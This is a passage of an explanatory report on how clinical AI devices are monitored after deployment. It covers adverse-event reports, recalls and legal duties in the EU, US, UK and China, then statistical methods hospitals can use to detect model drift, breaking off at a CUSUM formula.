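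Manufacturers classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Nothing in either death report suggests that the device was involved. In another case, software that assesses blood flow to the heart gave a negative result for a patient who later had severe chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the false result to one of its own analysts. The error was arguably a fault in the service the hospital bought, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm.

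The reports also lacked basic facts. None of the 943 recorded the type of place where the event happened, such as an intensive care unit or the patient's home. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13% for devices in general. Without a date, an investigator can't tell whether a failure came before or after a software update.

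In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and judged 108 of them potentially related to AI. Another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell.

From 2015 to October 2021, MAUDE received 266 reports on 25 machine-learning devices, 184 of them about a single mammography product. In 82% of the events, the main problem was the data going into the software, for example when a scan stopped halfway. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 events. Only 18 events began with a mistake in using the device, but 10 of those harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 that began with a device problem.

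### Recalls without reports

RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains that users may be able to keep a recalled device, and that the remedy for software is often an update. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices. Software problems, including wrong doses and scans sent to the wrong patient's file, caused 85 of the recalls. One recall concerned a product that missed so many cases that it delayed diagnosis and treatment, a kind of failure that individual reports tend not to reveal.

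Of the 40 recalled devices, 26 had no adverse event report. Ren and colleagues also searched public safety notices from 18 European countries, in which manufacturers tell customers about a problem and its remedy, and found neither a report nor a notice for 22 of their 43 recalled devices. Some records may have been missed because names were spelled differently. In other cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests and fixed it before it hurt anyone. Even so, a regulator who waited for reports would have had no warning about roughly half of the devices that were later recalled.

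Ren and colleagues also examined whether devices with weaker clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features, devices with missing information about such studies had about 1.4 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Devices with reported problems in use had about 3.3 times the recall rate of others, with a range of 0.97 to 10.71. Both estimates are uncertain because there were only 43 recalls to analyse.

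Recall rates differed more clearly by type of product. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the 664 that were software alone, the kind a hospital is most likely to install on its own server. Software has no battery or scanning arm to break, and its failures may also be harder to see.

### Two explanations for the low counts

The small number of reports could mean that AI devices seldom harm patients. The devices in Lin and colleagues' study were all in the FDA's middle risk class, and 77% were for radiology, where a doctor normally also looks at the image and can correct the software. Many tools only change the order in which scans are read or take a measurement. If such a tool fails one day in a hundred, the usual result may be a delay of a few minutes.

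The low counts could also mean that most harm goes unseen. In Montreal, clinicians flagged 41 missed findings in 13 weeks, whereas Lin and colleagues found 489 reports on 691 devices cleared over almost three decades. The Montreal errors were disagreements on a rating form, and most would not have met the legal test for a report. Still, they show that one hospital can collect many errors by asking its staff, few of which would ever reach a national database of serious events.

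A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe when most harm goes unreported. Suppose people report 6% of the serious injuries that an AI device causes, the share implied by the median for drug reactions, and that each report is independent. A device that had injured 20 patients would then have a 29% chance of having no reports. It would have to injure 49 before the chance of at least one report passed 95%. Nobody has measured the share for AI devices, and it could be lower, since a clinician may not know that software played a part.

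All three studies began with reports or recalls, so none could show which explanation is right. A better test would begin with patients. Researchers could compare an AI device's stored outputs with later diagnoses at a sample of hospitals, identify the events that should have been reported, and check how many had reached the manufacturer or the regulator. If they found few such events in, say, 100,000 uses, the device would look safe. If they found 50 and the regulator had received reports of only two, the reporting system would be at fault.

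They could also compare hospitals that send telemetry with hospitals that don't, using the same version of the same product. If patient records showed similar error rates but the connected hospitals filed several times as many reports per use, the missing connection would probably explain the difference. An editorial on the late reports, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), called for regulators to make searches of routine health data the main way to monitor all devices, with MAUDE as a supplement.

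### What changes when the maker has no connection

Suppose a monitoring program stops sending urgent alerts on 1 March, and a nurse notices in time to prevent harm. If the program sends data back to its maker, the failed alerts may appear in the maker's error log that day. Once an employee sees them and recognises the danger, the maker has 30 days to report the failure to the FDA.

Without a link, the maker learns of the failure only if someone complains or a technician visits. The hospital has no duty to report it, because nobody was hurt. If the technician first hears about it on a visit on 1 September, the maker's report is due on 1 October. By then, seven months have passed since the failure, and other hospitals may have had the same fault all that time without anyone breaking a reporting rule.

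A maker that hears about a failure may still be unable to explain it. The FDA notes that establishing a cause is especially hard if nobody has examined the device directly. DarioHealth couldn't investigate some complaints about its glucose meter because the customers stopped answering. The maker of locally run software can rerun a case only if the hospital kept the input, model version and settings and agrees to release them.

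Without telemetry, a US manufacturer's only remaining compulsory source of information is hospitals' reports of deaths and serious injuries. Of the 266 early reports on machine-learning devices, manufacturers submitted 241, and hospitals and other care facilities submitted 11. Some of the manufacturers' reports will have started with a call from a hospital, so hospitals contributed to more than 11. Still, these counts give little reason to expect that hospital reports would make up for the loss of telemetry.

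Researchers can't use public reports to measure the effect of running AI locally. The FDA removes the hospital's name before it publishes a report, and no public field records whether the software was connected to its maker. A report of a fault in a cloud service could look identical to a report of the same fault on an air-gapped server.

### ECRI's network for AI errors

Hospitals can also report outside the regulatory system. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it added a route specifically for AI errors (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). The service is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

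The new route covers more than medical devices. ECRI asks for reports on "AI tools and AI-enabled devices" in clinical or operational use, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. It names chatbots among the AI now in use, and its survey of hospital staff included ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Many such tools fall outside device law, though ECRI doesn't explicitly mention unregulated products. The route could also suit a hospital that runs an open-weight model it set up itself, because reporting doesn't require an outside manufacturer or a network connection to the software.

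ECRI's network is voluntary, so it will probably miss many of the same kinds of events that drug reporting misses. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had, and staff can't report errors they don't recognise. Nine percent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and didn't measure how often AI outputs are wrong.

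## Who has a legal duty to monitor and report

Most legal duties to monitor clinical AI fall on the manufacturer. But the manufacturer may receive no data from systems that run locally, and some hospitals build their own systems, which have no outside manufacturer.

Three examples show how the duties change. One hospital buys a certified program that detects brain bleeds and runs it with no connection to the vendor. Another downloads an open-weight model and sets it up to advise doctors on treatment. A third gives staff a general language model for writing notes, and some doctors also ask it for diagnoses.

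| | Certified bleed detector | Open-weight treatment adviser | General model for notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The company that sells it | EU: the hospital. US: possibly nobody | Nobody, unless the supplier or hospital gives it a medical purpose |
| Deployer | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital |
| Who must monitor | The company | EU: the hospital. US: nobody, if the software falls outside device law | Nobody clearly |
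| Who must report harm | The company, and US hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | EU: depends on national law. US: nobody, if the software falls outside device law | Nobody clearly |
| Main gap | Nobody has to measure accuracy at each hospital | No outsider routinely sees the results | The hospital may not know about the diagnoses |

### A certified device without a vendor connection

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires the company that sells the bleed detector to collect and analyse data on it for as long as it is in use. The company must have a monitoring plan and, for most diagnostic software, update a safety report every year or two. The regulation doesn't require the hospital to supply the data.

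The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI devices that an outside body must assess before sale, a group that covers most software that supports diagnosis or treatment. The Act calls the company the provider and the hospital the deployer. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Deployers may supply this data, but the article gives the provider no general right to demand it.

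Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, and 10 days if someone has died. But for medical devices, the duty covers only incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights. If the program misses a bleed and the patient dies, the company reports the death under device law. If a skin cancer program mostly misses melanomas in patients with dark skin, the company might also have to report it under the Act, because the failure could amount to discrimination.

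Article 26 would help a company without telemetry more, because it requires a hospital to monitor a high-risk system according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. Draft guidance from the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). EU device law leaves any such duty on hospitals to national governments.

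The company writes the instructions, so it could use them to require checks by the hospital, for example by telling it to compare the program's results with the final radiology reports every month and send the company the totals. The hospital would then have a legal duty to make the comparison. It is less clear that the hospital would have to send the totals, because the Act requires it to inform the company only "where relevant".

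In the United States, the FDA's quality rules require the company to handle complaints and monitor feedback. The company and the hospital must each report some kinds of harm. Neither has a general duty to find out how many bleeds the program misses at that hospital.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

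| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be limited |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI medical devices, including the hospital's duties under Article 26 |
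| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less certain because they are in a different chapter from the rules that the Omnibus postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, lists both articles as applying to makers of AI devices since 2 August 2026. If that is right, the Omnibus brought these two duties forward by a year, although it was meant to give companies more time.

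That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. The postponed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system. The Act also exempts systems that went on sale before that chapter applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So in December 2026, Articles 72 and 73 probably don't yet bind the maker of any AI device in a hospital.

The exemption could last well beyond 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a company that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that design without new obligations. So a private hospital that installs an unchanged bleed detector in 2029 may have no duty under the AI Act to monitor it. Air-gapped products could keep the exemption longest if their makers seldom update them. Public hospitals may have to comply by August 2030 if they count as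 public authorities.

Another proposal could remove the hospital's duty before it begins. In December 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act. Articles 26, 72 and 73 would no longer apply directly. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but it isn't yet law. If it passes in that form, lawmakers could preserve the hospital's duty to monitor and inform only by writing it into device law.

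### An open-weight model that the hospital sets up

A European hospital that downloads a model and turns it into a treatment adviser has made a medical device. The model's developer has not made one unless it offered the model for medical use. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts hospitals from most of the rules for manufacturers when they make a device and use it only in-house. Saint-Luc in Brussels notified the Belgian authorities of its assistant as an in-house device.

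The exemption applies only if the device meets the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements and the hospital makes and uses it under a suitable quality management system. The hospital must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well, and publish a declaration that identifies the device. It can't make devices on an industrial scale.

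The hospital can't transfer the device to another legal entity either. Shanghai's East Hospital supplied its Med-Go model to dozens of other institutions, so it couldn't have used this exemption in the EU. It would have had to become an ordinary manufacturer, with a duty to monitor the model at every site.

The in-house rule requires the hospital to review its experience with the device in clinical use, correct any problems, and give the national authority information on request. But the exemption also removes the manufacturer's duty to report serious incidents, unless national law adds one. If the adviser recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital must fix the fault, but the authority and other hospitals that run the same model may never hear about it.

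The AI Act may not close this gap. A device counts as high-risk under the Act's product rules only if an outside body must assess it, and in-house devices don't need that assessment. A hospital's own treatment-advice software therefore seems exempt from the duties in Articles 26, 72 and 73. Emergency triage software would be an exception, because the Act lists it separately as high-risk.

If a company builds a high-risk device on an open-weight model, then from August 2028 it and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information and technical help the company needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that built a certified device on Qwen3 would therefore need an agreement with Alibaba. The agreement would help the company understand the model, but neither company would learn from it what happens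 inside a hospital.

In the United States, the treatment adviser may fall outside device law because Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the exclusion covers software that displays medical information and makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. An assistant that reads a patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic could therefore be exempt, while the same model would be a device if it read the patient's chest X-ray.

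The FDA left more decision support software unregulated when it revised its guidance in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, a single recommendation was a reason to treat the software as a device. The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent approach "somewhat deregulatory".

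It is debatable whether a language model lets doctors review the basis for its advice. The assistant can show the laboratory results and guidelines it retrieved, and a doctor with enough time can check them. But its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. If the hospital concludes that the software qualifies for the exclusion, nobody has to report its errors to the FDA as device problems.

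### A general model that staff also use for diagnosis

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets in its labelling, instructions and advertising. A supplier that sells a language model for drafting letters doesn't become a device manufacturer when a doctor pastes in symptoms and asks for a diagnosis. Some health-care staff in Magdeburg used their hospital's general-purpose model for decision support.

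The hospital's duties depend on what it knew and approved. If it tells doctors to use the model for diagnosis, it has given the model a medical purpose, and in the EU it would probably need to meet the conditions for an in-house device. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. But if a few doctors use the model for diagnosis without permission, it is unclear whether the hospital has changed the model's purpose.

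This gives hospitals a reason not to study how staff use their models. A hospital that does may discover that its model is producing diagnoses and have to take responsibility for them, whereas one that doesn't can go on describing the model as a writing tool. Either hospital might still be liable for negligence after a patient is hurt, but a regulator wouldn't learn from that how often the model had been wrong.

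The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. That duty could cover a model that a hospital runs on its own server, but the developer can report only the incidents it learns of, and the hospital has no corresponding duty to tell it about them.

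### The FDA's plans and the responses

The FDA has asked for advice on monitoring AI devices but has not yet created a general duty to measure their accuracy in each hospital. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifespan, including how companies should describe their plans for monitoring performance. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview mentions no final version. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on planned software changes, which can let companies update a device without a new application. Neither draft nor final guidance is binding.

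In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. Comments were due that December. Congress also gave the agency 90 days after its 2026 budget passed to report whether it needed new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus told the FDA that it needed no new framework. They argued that quality rules already require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus added that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

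This argument has some force for connected products. A company that receives logs from every hospital could detect many faults under the existing rules, and a separate system for AI might only duplicate the paperwork. The argument is much weaker for a program that runs on a hospital's own server, because the company may receive no logs and doctors can't report a bleed that neither they nor the program noticed.

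In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health-care organisations, asked the FDA to add fields to its adverse-event reports for the stability of an algorithm and for differences between the training data and actual patients. It also suggested that manufacturers monitor riskier devices continuously, while other devices might only need periodic retesting.

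According to the letter, the current form "simply has categories for malfunctions, injury or death". This description omits the problem codes that reporters also choose from. Those codes don't specifically identify drift, so better fields would make reports more useful. However, they wouldn't produce reports of drift that nobody had detected.

The association wants vendors to be responsible for how their products perform over time. It reasonably argues that hospitals can't easily inspect the workings of a commercial model, and that rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor one. But the association doesn't propose that hospitals send vendors the data they would need. It also asks the FDA to exempt decision-support and administrative tools from any monitoring standards, partly because hospitals may use such tools for only a few months. That exemption would keep both the treatment adviser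 and the note-writing model outside the system.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new text or images. The agency asked for views on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, but the paper creates no duties. As of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. American hospitals that already use language models for clinical work are therefore probably using software that falls outside device law or that the FDA has never reviewed.

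The FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but doesn't want it applied to software that isn't legally a device. Neither measure reflects whether the manufacturer can see the device in use. An air-gapped product and a connected one could therefore receive the same risk rating, even though a fault in the air-gapped one might go unnoticed for months longer.

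Another proposal in the paper would let developers of general models give the FDA confidential information about those models. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a maker of gelatine capsules telling the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company that uses them. The information could help the FDA assess a device built on someone else's model. But developers would not have to submit it, and it would describe the model before a hospital had connected it to its own records.

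The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health-care providers again asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That is a good argument about testing before sale, but once a product runs on a hospital's own server, the hospital, not the developer, has the outputs and the diagnoses needed to check them.

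### The United Kingdom and China

In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. In England, a national standard called DCB0160 also requires organisations that deploy health software, including hospitals, to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and manage the risks while the software is in use. The standard covers health software that isn't a medical device, so a hospital that provides a model for clinical notes would have to consider the risk that staff might use it for diagnosis.

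Under monitoring rules in force since 2019, China requires hospitals to report suspected adverse events involving medical devices to the manufacturer. Hospitals must also report deaths to the authorities within 7 days, and serious injuries or events that could have caused serious injury within 20 days. US federal law does not require hospitals to report such near misses.

However, these rules cover only medical devices. Under classification principles that China's device regulator published in 2021, software generally isn't a medical device if it doesn't process data from one. A program that reads CT scans would count, but a DeepSeek model that reads only a patient's description of symptoms probably wouldn't. Many of the language models in Chinese hospitals may therefore fall outside the reporting rules.

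### When the customer withholds the data

A regulator can reasonably require a manufacturer to try to monitor its product, but not to know what a hospital has refused to tell it. EU law already works roughly this way. It requires the manufacturer to have a system for actively collecting data, but doesn't guarantee that every customer will cooperate. An authority could check whether the manufacturer had asked the hospital for error counts and given it a way to supply them without a network connection. For example, the program could produce a one-page summary every three months for staff to check for patient details and send by post.

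The lack of a data connection is a poor excuse if the company never asked the hospital for data. If it asked and the hospital refused, penalising the company would achieve little, but the authority could still question whether the company should keep supplying that hospital, especially if a fault in the product could kill someone before staff noticed.

A contract can fill much of this gap for a certified device. Before installation, the hospital could agree to send monthly totals of scans and failures, along with the software version, and to report any serious incident within a day. It could also agree to keep the evidence from a suspected error and let the company's engineers examine it on site. Most of this can be done without patient records leaving the hospital.

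Contracts have weaknesses that a legal duty wouldn't have. Some hospitals will refuse the terms, and their error rates may differ from those of hospitals that accept. The company's main remedy for a breach may be to end the licence, but switching off a program that doctors rely on could put patients at risk. The company may also prefer not to ask for such terms, because it has to report only the harm it learns about.

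A contract would help less with the other two systems. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model accepts a licence, which typically disclaims the developer's responsibility for the results. The developer has usually promised no support and has no reason to want the hospital's error counts. A contract for a general writing tool could require the supplier to help investigate errors, but if its terms forbid medical use, the supplier can deny responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. In both cases only the hospital can monitor the system, and a duty to do so would have to come from legislation or from whoever funds or accredits the hospital.

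## Detecting drift inside the hospital

A hospital that runs AI on its own server can use its own records to look for drift without the maker's help. Some checks use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can give a warning within days. Others score the model against labels (the correct answers) to show whether it has become less accurate, but labels can take months to collect.

### Why an unchanged model gets worse

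A model's parameters stay the same until someone replaces the file that holds them, but its accuracy can still fall because accuracy also depends on the patients, the equipment and medical practice. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. In the table, X stands for the model's inputs and Y for the correct answer.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
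|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | The hospital begins to treat younger patients |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common the disease is | P(X given Y) | An outbreak makes the disease more common |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X), what the inputs mean | P(X) | A new guideline changes who counts as having the disease |

These changes often happen together. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising too many false alarms. Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software, had built the model before COVID-19. According to *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023), the relationship between fever and sepsis was different in COVID patients than in most patients in the training data.

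Other models decline over years. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a national algorithm to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the algorithm's performance declined between 2016 and 2021, with pronounced changes during the pandemic. One likely cause was that hospitalisations and deaths became less common among the patients it scored, so more of its warnings were false.

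A model can also keep ranking patients correctly while its probabilities become wrong. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which this happened to models for acute kidney injury over nine years. They also give the example of a sepsis model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do. The model may still rank the sickest patients highest but underestimate their risk. If doctors act only when the predicted risk passes a fixed level, some of those patients will go untreated.

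Some changes last only a day or two. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) studied 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss appointments at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who misses an appointment a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who attends. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.646 on ordinary days and up to 0.084 lower in severe weather, a drop that a yearly average would largely hide.

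### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same population. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patients' ages have changed. For every age x, it calculates the share of patients who are that age or younger, first in the old data and then in the new. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

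D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With n old patients and m new ones, a gap is too large to put down to chance, at the usual 5% level, if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 1,000 patients in each group, the limit is 0.061. If 40% of the earlier patients but 52% of the new ones are 60 or younger, D is at least 0.12, so the test flags a change.

This test suits numerical inputs such as ages and blood values, but categories such as the type of scanner need a different one, the chi-square test. It compares the number of cases observed in each category with the number expected from the old data, and adds up (observed − expected)² / expected for every category. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a dashboard called Control Tower that uses both tests to compare the last two weeks of inputs with the training data. The dashboard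 also shows how much the model relies on each input, so staff can investigate the most important ones first.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Ages and blood pressures might each look the same as before while elderly patients with low blood pressure become more common. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many inputs at once:

MMD² = average similarity between pairs of old cases + average similarity between pairs of new cases − 2 × average similarity between an old case and a new one

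If the two groups come from the same population, the MMD is close to zero. MMD also works on scans once software has turned each image into a list of numbers. However, a poor choice of similarity measure can hide a real change. *Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a monitoring system that used MMD on hospital data without any labels. The system could detect changes such as laboratories switching to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that rises when the heart is damaged.

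### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model takes 48 inputs, including diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results, and estimates each patient's risk of hospitalisation over the next year. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from January 2018 to January 2019. Nurses follow patients up every six months to two years, depending on the estimated risk.

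In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system flagged a change in one of a model's inputs, the patient's latest level of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. An investigation found that Clalit had switched to a new LDH test kit in March. The values in the model's data changed gradually, presumably because each patient's old result stayed there until the next blood test. A nurse or doctor would have been unlikely to notice, since a single result from the new kit would have looked plausible.

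Noori and colleagues, some of whom work at Clalit's research institute, describe a simulation of how the new kit would have affected the predictions. The team reran the model every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the estimated risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 percentage point for about 1%.

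These effects are small, and the simulation didn't test whether any patient would have been called later. The case is still good evidence that a routine check on inputs can find a change within months and lead staff to its cause. If the model had relied more on LDH, the same change of kit could have moved many patients up or down the nurses' list.

### Counting positive results

The simplest check on outputs is to count how often the model gives a positive result. At one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of studies that an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guide for British hospitals, attributes the rise to the upgrade's changes to image contrast and processing. After staff set a new threshold for the upgraded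 software, the recall rate returned to an acceptable level and the tool still detected most cancers.

Smaller changes need a test. If the model flags a share p₁ of n₁ scans in one month and p₂ of n₂ scans in the next, and p is the share for both months together, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If a bleed detector flags 50 of 1,000 scans in May and 80 of 1,000 in June, a two-proportion z-test gives a z of 2.7, well above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The detector may be raising more false alarms, or more patients may have bleeds, for instance because a nearby trauma centre has closed.

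A detector can become less accurate without changing how many scans it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients scanned in May had a bleed, and the detector found 18 of them and raised 32 false alarms, flagging 50 scans in total. If it later finds only 12 of 20 bleeds and raises 38 false alarms, it will still flag 50 scans.

### Agreement with other models

A hospital can also run a second model on the same scan and check whether the two agree. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a version that their team at Stanford University built for brain bleeds. They trained five models with different designs to do the same task as the detector under test. For each scan, they calculated the percentage of the five that agreed with the detector. Low agreement is a signal for the radiologist to look more closely or ask for a second opinion.

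The method doesn't need access to the detector's parameters or training data, so it could work with a commercial product that has no link to its maker. The Stanford team tested it on nearly 3,000 scans. When the detector reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved overall accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When the detector reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common, but false warnings often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

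If 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the detector finds 18, only two of its roughly 950 negative results are wrong. If the five models disagree with the detector on 5% of those negatives, the radiologist gets about 48 warnings, at most two of which are for missed bleeds.

Fang and colleagues found that monitoring worked best with four or five models. Adding training data helped less after about a quarter of the full dataset, which is useful for a hospital with few labelled scans, but the hospital would still need some for every new task. The method performed unevenly across age, sex and racial groups, and it tended to fail on scans that radiologists find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds.

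The Stanford system assesses one scan at a time. To look for drift, a hospital could track average agreement from week to week. If agreement fell after a new scanner arrived, staff would have reason to check the detector's accuracy. Steady agreement would be weaker evidence that the detector was still accurate, because a new scanner could cause the same errors in all six models.

### Auditing a sample

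A hospital with labelled cases can measure an AI's accuracy directly. The Royal College of Radiologists sets out an example audit for AI that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) on chest X-rays. The figures in the example are hypothetical.

The audit starts in shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results. Staff compare these results with the radiologists' reports, which they can search by computer for "pneumothorax" while excluding phrases such as "no pneumothorax". If the AI and the report disagree, an expert ideally examines the image and decides who was right. Staff can then calculate two main measures:

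Sensitivity = cases the AI found / all real cases

Positive predictive value = cases the AI found / all X-rays the AI flagged

Staff also count the cases the AI found and the radiologist missed, as a share of all confirmed cases. After clinicians begin to see the AI's results, staff repeat the audit at intervals to look for drift. A department with little time can review just the X-rays the AI flagged, which gives the positive predictive value but not the number of cases the AI missed.

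In the College's example, disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, and the department reviews the affected cases. Whether the rise reflects a real change depends partly on how many cases each audit includes, which the College leaves to each department. With 100 cases in each audit, the z formula gives 1.6, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 300 in each, z is 2.7, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

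The protocol has two weaknesses. Experts examine only disagreements, so a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as a correct negative, and sensitivity looks higher than it is. Once the AI is live, radiologists may also start to follow its advice, which could reduce disagreement without improving accuracy. A department could reduce both problems by asking an expert who hasn't seen the AI's result to reread a random sample of X-rays.

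### What labels cost

Suppose a bleed detector normally finds 90% of bleeds, and the hospital wants to know if its sensitivity falls to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of patients with a bleed that it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, while 1.645 and 0.842 come from the chosen error rates. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the formula gives 69 patients with a bleed. If 2% of scans show a bleed, the hospital needs about 3,450 scans to find them, which takes 69 days at 50 scans a day.

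| Fall in sensitivity | Bleeds needed | Scans needed | Time at 50 scans a day | Time at 10 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 20 days | 100 days |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 69 days | 345 days |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 253 days | About 3.5 years |

During those 69 days, the detector would miss about 14 bleeds instead of the expected 7. An expert would need almost 290 hours to reread all 3,450 scans at five minutes each. Taking the labels from the reports radiologists already write would save most of that time, but the labels would omit any bleed the radiologist missed.

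Using labels is still far more practical than counting positive results. If the detector flags 5% of all scans, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers that share only to 4.8%, because so few scans show a bleed. By the same formula, the hospital would need about 72,000 scans to detect the change, which would take about four years at 50 scans a day.

### Adding up small losses

A hospital doesn't have to wait until it has a full sample before it looks at the results. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small losses as they occur:

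Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

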